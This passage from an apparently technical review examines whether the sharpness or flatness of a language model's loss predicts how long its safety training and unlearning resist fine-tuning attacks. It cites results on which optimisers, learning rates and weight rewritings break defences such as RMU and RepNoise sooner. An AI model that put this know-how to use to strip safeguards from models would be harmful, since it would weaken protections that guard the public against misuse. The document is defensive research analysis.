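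So here four times the curvature doubles the number of steps, whereas in the distance argument it halved the number. The two results are compatible because the distance argument is about the refusal loss, which the attack raises, while L describes the harmful loss, which the attack lowers. Rosati and colleagues doubt flattening for this reason and conclude that a defender should raise L instead.

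That conclusion doesn't follow from these bounds alone. They give a number of steps that is enough for any loss with a given L, but an attack may finish much sooner. Raising L removes a guarantee that the attack will be fast without proving that it will be slow. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) has L = 100. At a learning rate of 0.01, an attacker who starts at x = 1, y = 0 reaches the minimum in one step, while one who starts at x = 0, y = 1 takes 230 steps to get nine-tenths of the way there. Nesterov's rate is optimal in the sense that, for some losses, no method that uses only gradients can do substantially better, but a particular model's harmful loss may not be one of them.

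In the same example, flatness could slow a well-equipped attacker if the attack has to travel along y. The steep x direction keeps the learning rate low, so each step along the flat y direction makes little progress. This is the argument for a high condition number, and Rosati and colleagues accept that this kind of flatness might provide some resistance. If a defender instead divided all the curvature by ten, the attacker could multiply the learning rate by ten and follow exactly the same path.

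They also find signs of it in existing defences, including RepNoise, which tries to remove harmful information from the model's internal representations, and the unlearning methods NPO (negative preference optimisation) and GradDiff. The defended models' weight matrices were no more extreme than the undefended model's, so the defences were not working by inflating L through the weights. Gradients at the start of an attack were often larger than in the undefended model. But in runs where one of these three defences resisted the attack, training later reached a plateau where the gradients were small and the loss stopped falling. Measuring the slope at release would have missed this plateau.

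The learning-rate results fit this explanation. In the relearning tests on Llama-3.1-8B, raising the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ cut the steps needed for the undefended model from 93 to 30, about threefold. For the model treated with RMU, it cut them from more than 510 to 40, at least twelvefold. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, both would have fallen fivefold. Apparently the attack on the RMU model got stuck at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Some of the effect may come from rounding, which can erase very small weight updates.

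An attacker can also switch to an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature. With Adam at a low learning rate, the RMU and RepNoise models lasted all 510 steps. With AdaHessian, which estimates the curvature for each weight, they broke after about 183 and 65 steps respectively. AdaHessian is not faster in general, since it took 146 steps to break the undefended model and Adam took about 100. This suggests that flat directions gave the two defended models much of their protection, and that this protection depended on which optimiser the attacker used.

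Adam is also a problem for the opposite strategy, raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues report that their own method for this, SpecDef, can speed Adam up at mild settings because it makes the gradients larger.

### Curvature at the start and along the path

Sharpness measured before release describes the loss only near the released weights, and fine-tuning soon moves the weights out of that area. The safety-trained Llama model of Guo and colleagues had a Fisher sharpness about 100 times lower than the original across most of its layers. If that reflected curvature, the weights would have to move ten times as far before refusals failed. Yet 25 steps of training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 59.6%. The same training raised the original model's rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. The extra safety training helped a little, but these figures don't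 appear to show a tenfold difference. Either the flatness did not last, as the elevenfold rise in the last layer suggests, or the loss was never that flat and the empirical Fisher mostly reflected more confident refusals.

Springer and colleagues calculate that moving the weights a short way in a random direction would barely raise the refusal loss, because a model with billions of weights has only a few steep directions. Fine-tuning on harmless data does break refusals, so its direction can't be random. The researchers propose that its path starts out nearly perpendicular to the steep directions and then bends towards them.

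A model with two weights shows how. Let the refusal loss be ½λy², so that refusals depend only on y, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + cxy. Both weights start at zero. At first, training increases x and leaves y alone. But as x grows, the fine-tuning loss acquires a slope of cx in the y direction, and y starts to move. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small t, x is about t and y is about −½ct², so the refusal loss is about

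λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 1, the refusal loss is 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16, so refusal can seem to collapse suddenly even though the loss grows smoothly.

In this example, flattening the refusal loss by dividing λ by four makes a given amount of damage take only 1.4 times as long, compared with twice as long in the distance argument. The coupling c matters more, but it is a property of the fine-tuning loss, so it can't be measured from the refusal loss. A model with λ = 25 and c = 2 loses its refusals at the same rate as one with λ = 100 and c = 1. A developer who measured only the sharpness of the refusal loss would wrongly expect the first model to keep its refusals longer.

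Springer and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a quartic scaling law. It requires the curvature of the refusal loss to lie mostly in a few directions and the first fine-tuning gradient to be nearly perpendicular to them. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then bend the path towards those directions with a strength of at least γ. The proof treats training as plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and uses either the ideal released model described above or a weaker condition that gives the same quadratic lower bound. The conclusion is that early in training the refusal loss rises at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. (The formal statement includes an extra factor of λ, but the definition of γ already accounts for the curvature.)

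The proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for the refusal loss has an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved. Since that distance grows with t, the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.01 it is a hundred times larger, ignoring constants. The error could therefore outweigh the quartic term in early training, where the law is supposed to hold. The two-weight example avoids this problem only because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic.

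The experiments don't settle this question because they don't track how the refusal loss grows over time. Springer and colleagues instead compare fine-tuned models by how much their weight changes overlap with the steep directions of the original Fisher matrix. When all the weights were trainable, the overlap was larger for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary tasks. With low-rank adapters, there was no clear relationship. This is some evidence that the steep directions matter, but the overlap can be calculated only after fine-tuning, because it depends on the weight changes.

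Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether a harmless starting direction is enough. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient on harmful data, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama on the 100 least similar examples. Afterwards, 53% to 55% of the models' answers were unsafe, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. The safer starting direction helped, but refusals still fell sharply. The path may have bent during training, which could explain the drop, but they did not measure this.

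The quartic law doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Springer and colleagues put harmful data in a separate category, where the gradient points partly along the steep directions from the start. The weights then move along those directions in proportion to t, and the refusal loss rises in proportion to t². Dividing the curvature by four therefore doubles the time to reach a given refusal loss, as in the distance argument, provided the curvature stays low along the way.

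### What each theory predicts

The table shows how flattening each loss should change the number of steps it takes to break the model. A fixed learning rate is the same for every model, while a tuned learning rate is the one that works best for each model.

| Flattened loss | Learning rate | Distance | Small slope | Convergence rate | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Fixed | More steps | No prediction | No prediction | More steps if the loss stays flat along the path; a smaller gain on harmless data |
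| Refusal | Tuned | More steps, unless the highest workable rate also rises | No prediction | No prediction | As for a fixed rate, unless the highest workable rate also rises |
| Forget | Fixed | More steps if the slope is also small | No prediction | No prediction | More steps if the loss stays flat along the path |
| Forget | Tuned | As for a fixed rate, unless the highest workable rate also rises | No prediction | No prediction | As for a fixed rate, unless the highest workable rate also rises |
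| Harmful | Fixed | No prediction | More steps | More steps at a low rate; fewer at a rate where the sharp loss diverges | Depends on the slope and curvature further along |
| Harmful | Tuned | No prediction | More steps only if steep directions keep the rate low | No gain, and possibly fewer steps, if the loss is flatter in every direction | Depends on the slope and curvature further along |

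## Can sharpness change while the model's behaviour stays the same?

Sharpness can change by any amount while the model's behaviour stays the same. Many different settings of a model's weights produce exactly the same outputs, and the loss can be much sharper around one setting than another. Moving between these settings is called reparametrization. It complicates all the predictions in the last table, because a developer or an attacker could use it to change a model's sharpness without changing any of its answers.

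### One function, two sets of weights

A model with two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b can learn to output 1 with weights (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian wherever ab = 1 has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0, for the direction in which a grows and b shrinks to match, and a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The loss is about fifty times sharper at (10, 0.1), although the model's output is the same.

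Changing a and b while keeping ab = 1 can make the curvature, a² + b², arbitrarily large. For example, (100, 0.01) has a curvature of about 10,000. But the curvature can't fall below 2, because a² + b² is never less than 2ab.

Suppose an attacker trains the output towards 0, and the safeguard counts as broken once the output is between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker's loss is ½(ab)², so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ηb² and b by 1 − ηa². The table also includes an attacker that roughly imitates Adam by moving each weight a fixed amount downhill at each step.

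| Attacker's updates | Steps from (1, 1) | Steps from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 500 | 7 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.05 | 10 | Never |
| Fixed moves of 0.001 | 293 | 50 |
| Fixed moves of 0.2 | 2 | 26 |

At the low learning rate, the sharper version breaks about 70 times sooner. At the higher rate it never breaks, because the first step multiplies b by −4 and the output swings from 1 to −4, then to about 16 and −54. Steps of a fixed size can't keep growing like this, but large ones make b jump back and forth across zero, so the order reverses here too.

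An attacker who can choose the learning rate for gradient descent needs only one step in either case, using a rate between about 0.3 and 1.7 from (1, 1) or between about 0.005 and 0.015 from (10, 0.1). So the rewriting mainly changes which learning rates work. For small steps, the output shrinks by a fraction of about η(a² + b²) per step, so raising the curvature fiftyfold has the same effect as raising the learning rate fiftyfold. That is why the sharp version takes 7 steps at a rate of 0.001, close to the 10 steps the flat one takes at 0.05.

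### An old objection with a different conclusion

This problem first came up in a debate about whether flat minima generalise better to data the model has not seen. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) studied networks built from rectifiers, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α doesn't change what the network computes.

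Rescaling divides the enlarged layer's gradient by α and its curvature by α². It multiplies the shrunken layer's gradient and curvature by the same factors. Because the gradient and curvature in each layer shrink or grow together, rescaling alone can't separate their effects.

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent one, with the same outputs, whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. The trace can also be made arbitrarily large, because at a minimum it is at least as large as the top eigenvalue. In a deep network they can inflate many eigenvalues at once, so a measure that ignores a few steep directions can still be inflated. Worst-case sharpness can be inflated too, by shrinking one layer until it fits inside the search ball. The ball then contains a point where that layer is all zeros and the network gives the same output for every input.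 They could not find a similar way to inflate a version of worst-case sharpness that searches only a random subspace.

This is a serious objection to using sharpness to explain generalisation. Test error depends only on the function, so a number that can change freely while the function stays fixed can't explain it by itself. But resistance to fine-tuning also depends on the weights, because they affect how many steps it takes to break the model. In the example above, rewriting changed both the sharpness and how long the attack took. Sharpness could therefore still matter for resistance, but any relationship has to be stated for a particular optimiser and learning rate.

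Training will not usually undo the rewriting. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient is perpendicular to directions along which a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged. In the example, that direction at (a, b) is (a, −b) and the attacker's gradient is (ab², a²b), so their dot product is zero. This keeps a² − b² constant when gradient descent takes very small steps, so an attack that starts at (10, 0.1) stays lopsided. In the paper's test on a small attention model, the share of the gradient along the symmetry was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding, compared with 0.35 when random numbers replaced the gradient.

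### Where language models have this freedom

Modern language models rarely use plain rectifiers, but they have plenty of other symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects many of them. The most general kind arises wherever a model multiplies by two matrices in a row with no other operation between them. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any invertible matrix g of the right size.

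Attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other, has two such pairs of matrices in every head. One pair produces queries and keys, and only the product of the two matrices affects the scores. Similarly, the other pair produces values and carries them to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head works with 128 numbers, so g is a 128 × 128 matrix with 16,384 entries. The model has 32 layers with eight sets of values each, so the value-output pairs alone give about 4.2 million numbers that can vary without affecting any answer.

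Llama models encode a word's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) points out that these rotations rule out most of the ways to change the query and key matrices without changing the model's behaviour. A change has to cancel out at every position, so it can only rotate and rescale each of the 64 pairs separately, which leaves 128 free numbers per set of keys instead of 16,384. Multiplying all the queries by ten and dividing all the keys by ten still leaves the behaviour the same, but changes the sharpness. The value matrices don't have this restriction because the model does not rotate values.

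In the layers between attention blocks, whether weights can be rescaled without changing the model's outputs depends on the activation function. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that rescaling across GELU, a smoothed rectifier, preserves the outputs only approximately. Llama's version of these layers also has a matrix whose output is multiplied by a separate signal without passing through an activation. Scaling that matrix up and the next one down by the same factor leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

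Normalisation layers allow another kind of rewriting. They rescale their input to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before such a layer by ten leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient for those weights by ten and their curvature by 100. Unlike in the a × b example, rewriting can make the loss as flat in those weights as anyone wants. A developer could therefore report a large fall in curvature that an attacker could cancel by using a higher learning rate for those weights.

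Low-rank adapters have the two-matrix symmetry because each is a product BA. At rank 8, g has 64 free numbers. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the adapter has no effect at first. Doubling A at that point doesn't change the model, but it doubles the gradient for B and quadruples the curvature. Two laboratories could measure the sharpness of the same released model through adapters and differ by a factor of four, only because one started A at twice the scale. In an attack, the defender doesn't control this scale because the attacker chooses it.

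### Correcting the measure

Adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's change relative to its size, is the best-known attempt to remove this ambiguity. At (*a*, *b*) = (10, 0.1), *a* can move 100 times as far as *b*. The rescaled Hessian then has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) at every point with *ab* = 1, so its largest eigenvalue is always 2. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure in *ASAM* and proved that it stays the same under any rescaling of individual units that leaves the loss unchanged.

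Using one scale for each convolution filter (a small group of weights in an image network) works, but using one scale for a whole layer does not, because a rewriting may enlarge some units in the layer and shrink others. Biases need separate treatment. In practice, the method also adds a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, which makes the invariance slightly inexact.

That constant matters a great deal for adapters, because without it a weight of exactly zero can't move. In a fresh adapter B is zero, and changing A has no effect while B stays zero. Without the constant, adaptive sharpness measured through the adapter would therefore be zero for every model, however fragile its safeguards. Adding the constant lets B move, but the result would then depend largely on the value chosen for it.

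Adaptive sharpness is designed to be unaffected by rescaling, but it can still change when weights are mixed together in a way that leaves the model's output the same. Suppose a model outputs u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, with u and v both equal to (1, 0) and a target of 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the output at 1. The ordinary curvature stays at 2, but adaptive sharpness falls from 2 to 1.

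Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, identify this as a particular problem for attention, where any invertible matrix can mix the weights. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and gives a move the same length at every equivalent setting. It also measures the worst change along curved paths that fit this geometry, instead of along straight lines. Keeping only the simplest approximation to these paths gives adaptive sharpness, but they needed the higher-order terms to recover a correlation with generalisation.

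Geodesic sharpness corrects only for the symmetries that someone has worked out and built into it. Approximate symmetries, such as rescaling across a GELU, don't fit the theory exactly. A perfect correction can also remove information that is useful for forecasting attacks. A fully corrected measure must give the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) the same score because they produce the same behaviour, so it can't predict that gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 breaks the first in 500 steps and the second in 7.

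### What happened when researchers tested sharpness on generalisation

The nearest precedent is using sharpness to predict generalisation, which researchers have studied for much longer. The early evidence for adaptive sharpness was good. Kwon and colleagues trained image classifiers with different settings and compared their sharpness with the gap between training and test loss. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation was 0.174 for ordinary worst-case sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version.

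Most of the improvement seems to have come from the comparisons where only weight decay varied, in which the correlation rose from −0.297 to 0.534. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights, so a correction for the size of the weights should help most there. When only the learning rate varied, the correlation barely changed, from 0.563 to 0.577. With dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, the corrected measure did slightly worse.

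The correlation between sharpness and test error did not hold in larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in 56 image transformers whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on whether they corrected for the models' confidence. Among 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Some of those versions made twice as many errors as others on a difficult test set, so they differed enough for a correlation to show.

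They then tried smaller models that fitted their training data almost perfectly, in case the earlier models had been too far from a minimum. Among 200 convolutional networks, sharpness closely tracked test error within groups trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the groups, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, again depending on the confidence correction. Sharpness could likewise correctly rank versions of one safety defence but fail to rank different defences.

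Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate used in training, with higher rates giving flatter models. This could produce misleading correlations in either direction. In image models fine-tuned from CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, high learning rates damaged useful features from pretraining, so the flatter models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. Learning rate could also be a confounder in safety training. If one developer applied a defence at a higher learning rate than another, its model could be both flatter and further from its original weights, and either difference might affect its durability.

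Later work has not settled the question. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the weak results in transformers to symmetries that adaptive sharpness ignores, and report that geodesic sharpness correlates with generalisation more strongly than any earlier measure they know of, in both image and language models. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on synthetic tasks both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly, depending on the shape of the boundary they have to learn. That difference comes from the function itself, so correcting for symmetry would not remove it. Similarly, for safety losses, two defences might teach different ways of refusing, one of which needs a sharper function but is no easier to remove.

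### Raising the curvature of real models

Rosati and colleagues have run the most direct test of reparametrization in language models. Their defence, SpecDef, enlarges parts of some weight matrices and adds matrices that cancel the effect. Even at extreme settings, it changed the model's scores on five benchmarks by no more than about one point. They intended it to raise curvature so much that training becomes impossible. They also applied a much milder version to models already treated with other defences and measured how long relearning took.

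The table below gives the average number of steps to reach 60% accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, with the attack again limited to 510 steps.

| Model | Original weights | After a modest rise in curvature |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Over 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Over 510 | 26 |
| SimNPO | Over 510 | 56 |
| NPO-SAM | Over 510 | 70 |
| NPO | Over 510 | 73 |
| GradDiff | Over 510 | 196 |
| TAR | Over 510 | 70, with at least one collapse |
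| Undefended | 100 | 20 |

The figure for TAR is not strictly a number of steps to break, because at least one of its runs ended when the model's perplexity doubled, and the average final accuracy was 51%, below the threshold. GradDiff's average is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 120 steps. For the other five defences, rewriting the weights clearly removed most of the resistance they had shown at this learning rate, while leaving the model's answers essentially unchanged.

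Rosati and colleagues take this as further evidence that the defences had worked through flat directions in the harmful loss, which the higher curvature destroyed. But the undefended model also broke five times sooner, even though it had no defence to destroy, which makes their conclusion harder to support. In the a × b example, raising the curvature has the same effect as raising the learning rate, and that could explain much of the result.

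Their other tests support this explanation. Without any rewriting, raising the learning rate fivefold cut the number of steps needed to break the undefended model to 30, RMU and RepNoise to 40, SimNPO to 63 and NPO to 66. These numbers are slightly higher than those in the table for four of the five models, and slightly lower for NPO. The models also break in nearly the same order, with the undefended model first and GradDiff last in both cases. This suggests that the modest rewriting had roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate five- to eightfold.

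Both explanations could be true, because a higher learning rate should defeat a defence that relies on flat directions. The experiment can't show whether the higher curvature did anything that a higher learning rate would not. Researchers could test this by attacking the rewritten models again at lower learning rates. If RMU then lasted more than 510 steps, the rewriting would have changed only the effective learning rate. If RMU still broke quickly at every rate that allowed training, the rewriting would have removed a real obstacle. SpecDef also adds trainable matrices to the model, so the test would need a control with the same extra matrices and no rise in curvature.

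Much larger rises in curvature had the opposite effect. Rosati and colleagues tried six SpecDef settings on a Llama model treated with ELM, another unlearning method. Every relearning run collapsed, except for some at the weakest setting and lowest learning rate. The models typically became useless within 10 to 50 steps, with accuracy close to guessing.

Harmful fine-tuning was less predictable. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended Llama model took 293 steps to break. With SpecDef at its weakest setting, the three runs stopped after 33 steps on average, at an average harmfulness of 67%. At least one of them had collapsed, but the average suggests that others had become harmful much sooner than the undefended model did. Only the strongest setting made every run collapse at every learning rate. Results were similar for the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B, where the average fell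 from 580 steps to 16 at a weak setting and every run collapsed at a stronger one.

Even within one model, a modest rise in curvature speeds up the attack and a large one stops it, and the turning point depends on the learning rate. Two correlations between curvature and resistance could therefore have opposite signs and both be correct for the attacks they included. One calculated only from models with modestly different curvature could suggest that flatness protects safeguards, while one that included SpecDef models could suggest that sharpness does.

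Experiments that seem similar can also have opposite effects on attack speed. The attacks here became faster, but when the same group rescaled attention weights in their hitting-time paper, the attack became slower. The two results are compatible because rescaling can either speed up or slow down training. Function-preserving rewriting therefore has no single expected effect on durability.

Despite these results, extreme sharpness is not a secure defence. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo any protection that slows training in this way, though the effort required grows with the strength of the protection.

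### What a usable predictor must ignore

Two models that behave identically can still change differently under an attacker's optimiser. Whether a good predictor should give them the same score therefore depends on what the developer wants to forecast.

A predictor for one specific attack should be unaffected only by the rewritings of the model that also leave the attack's optimiser unaffected. Plain gradient descent takes an equivalent path if someone reorders a model's units or rotates the weights, but not if they rescale one layer against another. Ordinary Hessian eigenvalues also stay the same under reordering and rotation but change under rescaling, so the uncorrected measure suits this attack better. Adam is unaffected by reordering but sensitive to both rotation and rescaling, because it scales the update for each weight separately. A predictor for Adam would have to include this scaling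 as well as the learning rate.

At the other extreme, some optimisers make progress that depends on the function the model computes, not on which weights compute it. In the a × b example, suppose the attacker multiplies each gradient by the square of the corresponding weight. Each step then changes a and b by the same percentage, which depends only on their product. At a learning rate of 0.001, the attack takes about 750 steps from either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step using the Fisher matrix, extends this idea to whole networks. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes it as the update that respects the symmetries of attention. A fully corrected sharpness measure would suit this kind of attacker, but published attacks on safeguards mostly use Adam.

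In the SpecDef experiments, the effect of the rewriting depended on the optimiser. At its weakest setting, the rewriting cut the steps needed by Muon, an optimiser that reshapes the update for each weight matrix, from 316 to 140 at the highest learning rate tested. The same setting caused every run to collapse with Sophia, which estimates the curvature for each weight. The model and its answers were the same in both cases, so no single sharpness score could have predicted both results.

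A developer who publishes a model's weights needs to predict how well the model will resist the best available attack. The attacker can choose the optimiser and learning rate, and can also rewrite the weights before training. If rewriting takes no effort, equivalent models are equally easy to break, because the attacker can turn either one into the other. The predictor must therefore stay the same under every function-preserving rewriting, and under any change that a different learning rate would cancel. This rules out raw eigenvalues, traces and sharpness at a fixed radius. The lowest sharpness that any rewriting can reach would work for a × b, where it is 2 for both versions. It would fail for a model with normalisation layers, where the lowest value for the weights before those layers is zero.

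Raw sharpness may still be good enough for comparing defended versions of one base model. Ordinary training with small steps moves the weights very little along symmetry directions, so versions trained from the same starting point should keep roughly the same balance between layers. Adam and weight decay weaken this argument, but Rosati and colleagues found that the defences they examined left the overall size of the weight matrices almost unchanged. Models from different families have no shared starting point, so a difference in raw sharpness between a Llama and a Qwen model could come entirely from how their developers initialised, normalised and trained them.

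## Do released models with flatter surroundings take longer to break?

Nobody seems to know yet. The most direct tests each compare two released models, and they disagree.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made an early attempt to predict fine-tuning damage from how a model behaves when its weights are changed. They added random noise to the weights of four open-weight chat models and measured how often each still refused harmful requests. Small changes barely affected refusal rates, but past a certain distance from the original weights, the rates dropped sharply. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance the "safety basin".

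To pick a direction, they draw a random number for every weight and then rescale each layer separately:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the random direction for layer i and θᵢ is that layer's weights. Noise of size α = 0.1 moves each layer by a tenth of the norm of its weights. This scaling removes the effect of rewriting the model with one whole layer scaled up and another down, but not the effect of rescaling or mixing units within a layer.

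They divide each direction into 20 steps and give the model 80 harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench at each one. An answer counts as a successful attack if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. If S(α) is the percentage of successful attacks, the VISAGE score is

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5, wherever S(α) < 100

They average this over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood.

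VISAGE averages safety scores and doesn't measure curvature. Taken literally, the formula also leaves out every point where attacks always succeed, so it ignores most of the information about the basin's width. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond scores 100, and so does a model whose cutoff is α = 0.05. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest that future work measure width separately.

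The refusal-phrase test also adds some noise. The sample answers from Llama-2-7B-chat at α = 0.5 and −0.5 are gibberish. They contain no refusal phrases, so the test counts them as successful attacks. The model fluently answers a request for help with computer viruses at α = −0.25 but refuses it at α = 0.25, so the basin can be lopsided even along a single direction.

### Llama 2 against Vicuna

Peng and colleagues scored four models but fine-tuned only two, Llama-2-7B-chat (score 85.32) and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 (score 73.26). They trained all the weights for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of the 520 AdvBench requests for which the attack succeeded.

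| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| 50 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 96.7 |

Llama has the higher VISAGE score and did slightly better each time, so Peng and colleagues conclude that the score measures fine-tuning risk in advance. But a meaningless score would rank two models correctly half the time, and the gaps are small. If we treat the 520 requests as a random sample, the gap is about two standard errors after 10 examples and about one after 100, without accounting for variation between training runs. On the 80-request test, both models reached 100% after 100 examples.

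Both models had lost most of their safeguards by the first measurement, so the experiment can't show which took longer to break. Peng and colleagues saved the weights after each pass through the data, but they used them to plot the path out of the basin, not to count how many steps each model took to break.

The two models share a pretrained base, which makes this a fairer comparison than most, but they differ in their later training and in their default system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a user's request). The attack success rate before fine-tuning, which is far easier to measure than VISAGE, also ranks Llama ahead of Vicuna, so VISAGE did not improve the prediction for this pair.

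The score also varies for reasons unrelated to the weights. A second table in the paper gives Vicuna 77.37 instead of 73.26, apparently with the same prompt. That 4.11-point difference is a third of the gap between the two models. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scores 74.11 with its default prompt, 20.78 with no prompt and 86.24 with a prompt optimised for safety. Version 0.2 scores higher than v0.1 when each uses its default prompt, but lower when both use Llama 2's. Anyone who downloads a model can delete the prompt, so a score that depends on it may overstate the protection in the weights.

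The training data affected attack success much more than the 12-point gap in VISAGE did. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, attack success stayed below 2% for both models. VISAGE makes no assumptions about the fine-tuning data, which they present as an advantage, but it therefore gives the same forecast for the harmful run and the mixed one.

### A second pair in the opposite order

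Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report VISAGE scores for two other models in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, although they weren't testing the score's predictions. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 78.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.7. The researchers trained both models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly instruction dataset, choosing the examples in three different ways.

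| Examples chosen | Qwen (VISAGE 78.5) | Llama (VISAGE 67.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gradients of middling size | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| At random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

Qwen started with the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate but ended up less safe in all three runs, so neither measure predicted the order correctly.

This is only one counterexample, because all three runs use the same two models. Bach and colleagues also calibrated the range of noise separately for each model, so the two scores may not be on the same scale. Another comparison in the paper, apparently made after training on four tasks in a row, had the opposite result. Attack success was 18.3% for Llama and 10.2% for Qwen when the researchers used examples with middling gradients. VISAGE would therefore have ranked the models correctly for the longer training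 but not for the shorter training.

VISAGE scores taken after fine-tuning did track the damage within each model. Qwen's score fell to 65.5, 57.0 and 48.8 in the three runs, and attack success was higher in the runs where the score was lower. But the score partly measures how often the fine-tuned model refuses, so it isn't a forecast of the damage.

### Larger models have wider basins

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The smallest had no clear basin. The basin became wider and more distinct as the models grew, and it was nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion-weight model as in the 7-billion-weight one. Chen and colleagues added equal noise to every weight, so differences in typical weight size could explain some of this. But Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer and also found a wider basin in Llama-2-13B-chat than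 in the 7-billion-weight version.

Within the basin, noise can change what a model writes without making it less safe. Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help hacking a government database. Every copy refused, though the wording varied.

They conclude that larger models resist fine-tuning better. They didn't attack models of different sizes to check, and instead rely on a theorem. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, and let p be the average share of safe answers under that noise. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the share of safe answers, again averaged over noise, is at least

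Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for every direction, including the worst one, but it applies only to a model that has noise added to its weights.

The guarantee covers only a very short distance. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the values Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B, it falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004. Noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 251, so a basin that extends 251 units in typical directions guarantees safety for only a tiny fraction of a unit in the worst direction. Doubling the width of the basin would double the guaranteed distance to about 0.008.

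The table compares these distances with how far various kinds of training moved the model's weights.

| Distance from Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Guarantee falls to 50% | 0.004 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version | 152 |
| Typical edge of the basin | 251 |

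All these versions are inside the basin, including the one trained on harmful data. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the distance of 0.071 comes from the ten-step harmful run described earlier. If it does, and that run broke the safeguard, the attack succeeded by moving the model about 1/3,500 of the basin's radius. The official later version moved about 2,000 times as far, and their plots suggest that it stayed safe.

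The paper gives two inconsistent sizes for the basin. In one place it reports that the safety score stays constant only up to noise of 0.001 per weight, and in another that it stays constant up to 0.01 in more than 90% of directions. Even noise of 0.001 per weight moves the model a total distance of about 84, more than a thousand times as far as the harmful fine-tuning moved it.

Chen and colleagues give another reason for optimism about large models. In theory, a very wide network has to move its weights less to learn a new task, so ordinary fine-tuning should stay within the basin. But harmful behaviour is also a new task, so the same argument implies that an attacker wouldn't have to move the weights far either.

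### How a wide basin can hide a steep drop

As explained earlier, random noise barely touches the few steep directions on which refusals depend. Springer and colleagues calculate that a random move of length η raises the refusal loss by an average of about

η² × Tr(F) / (2n)

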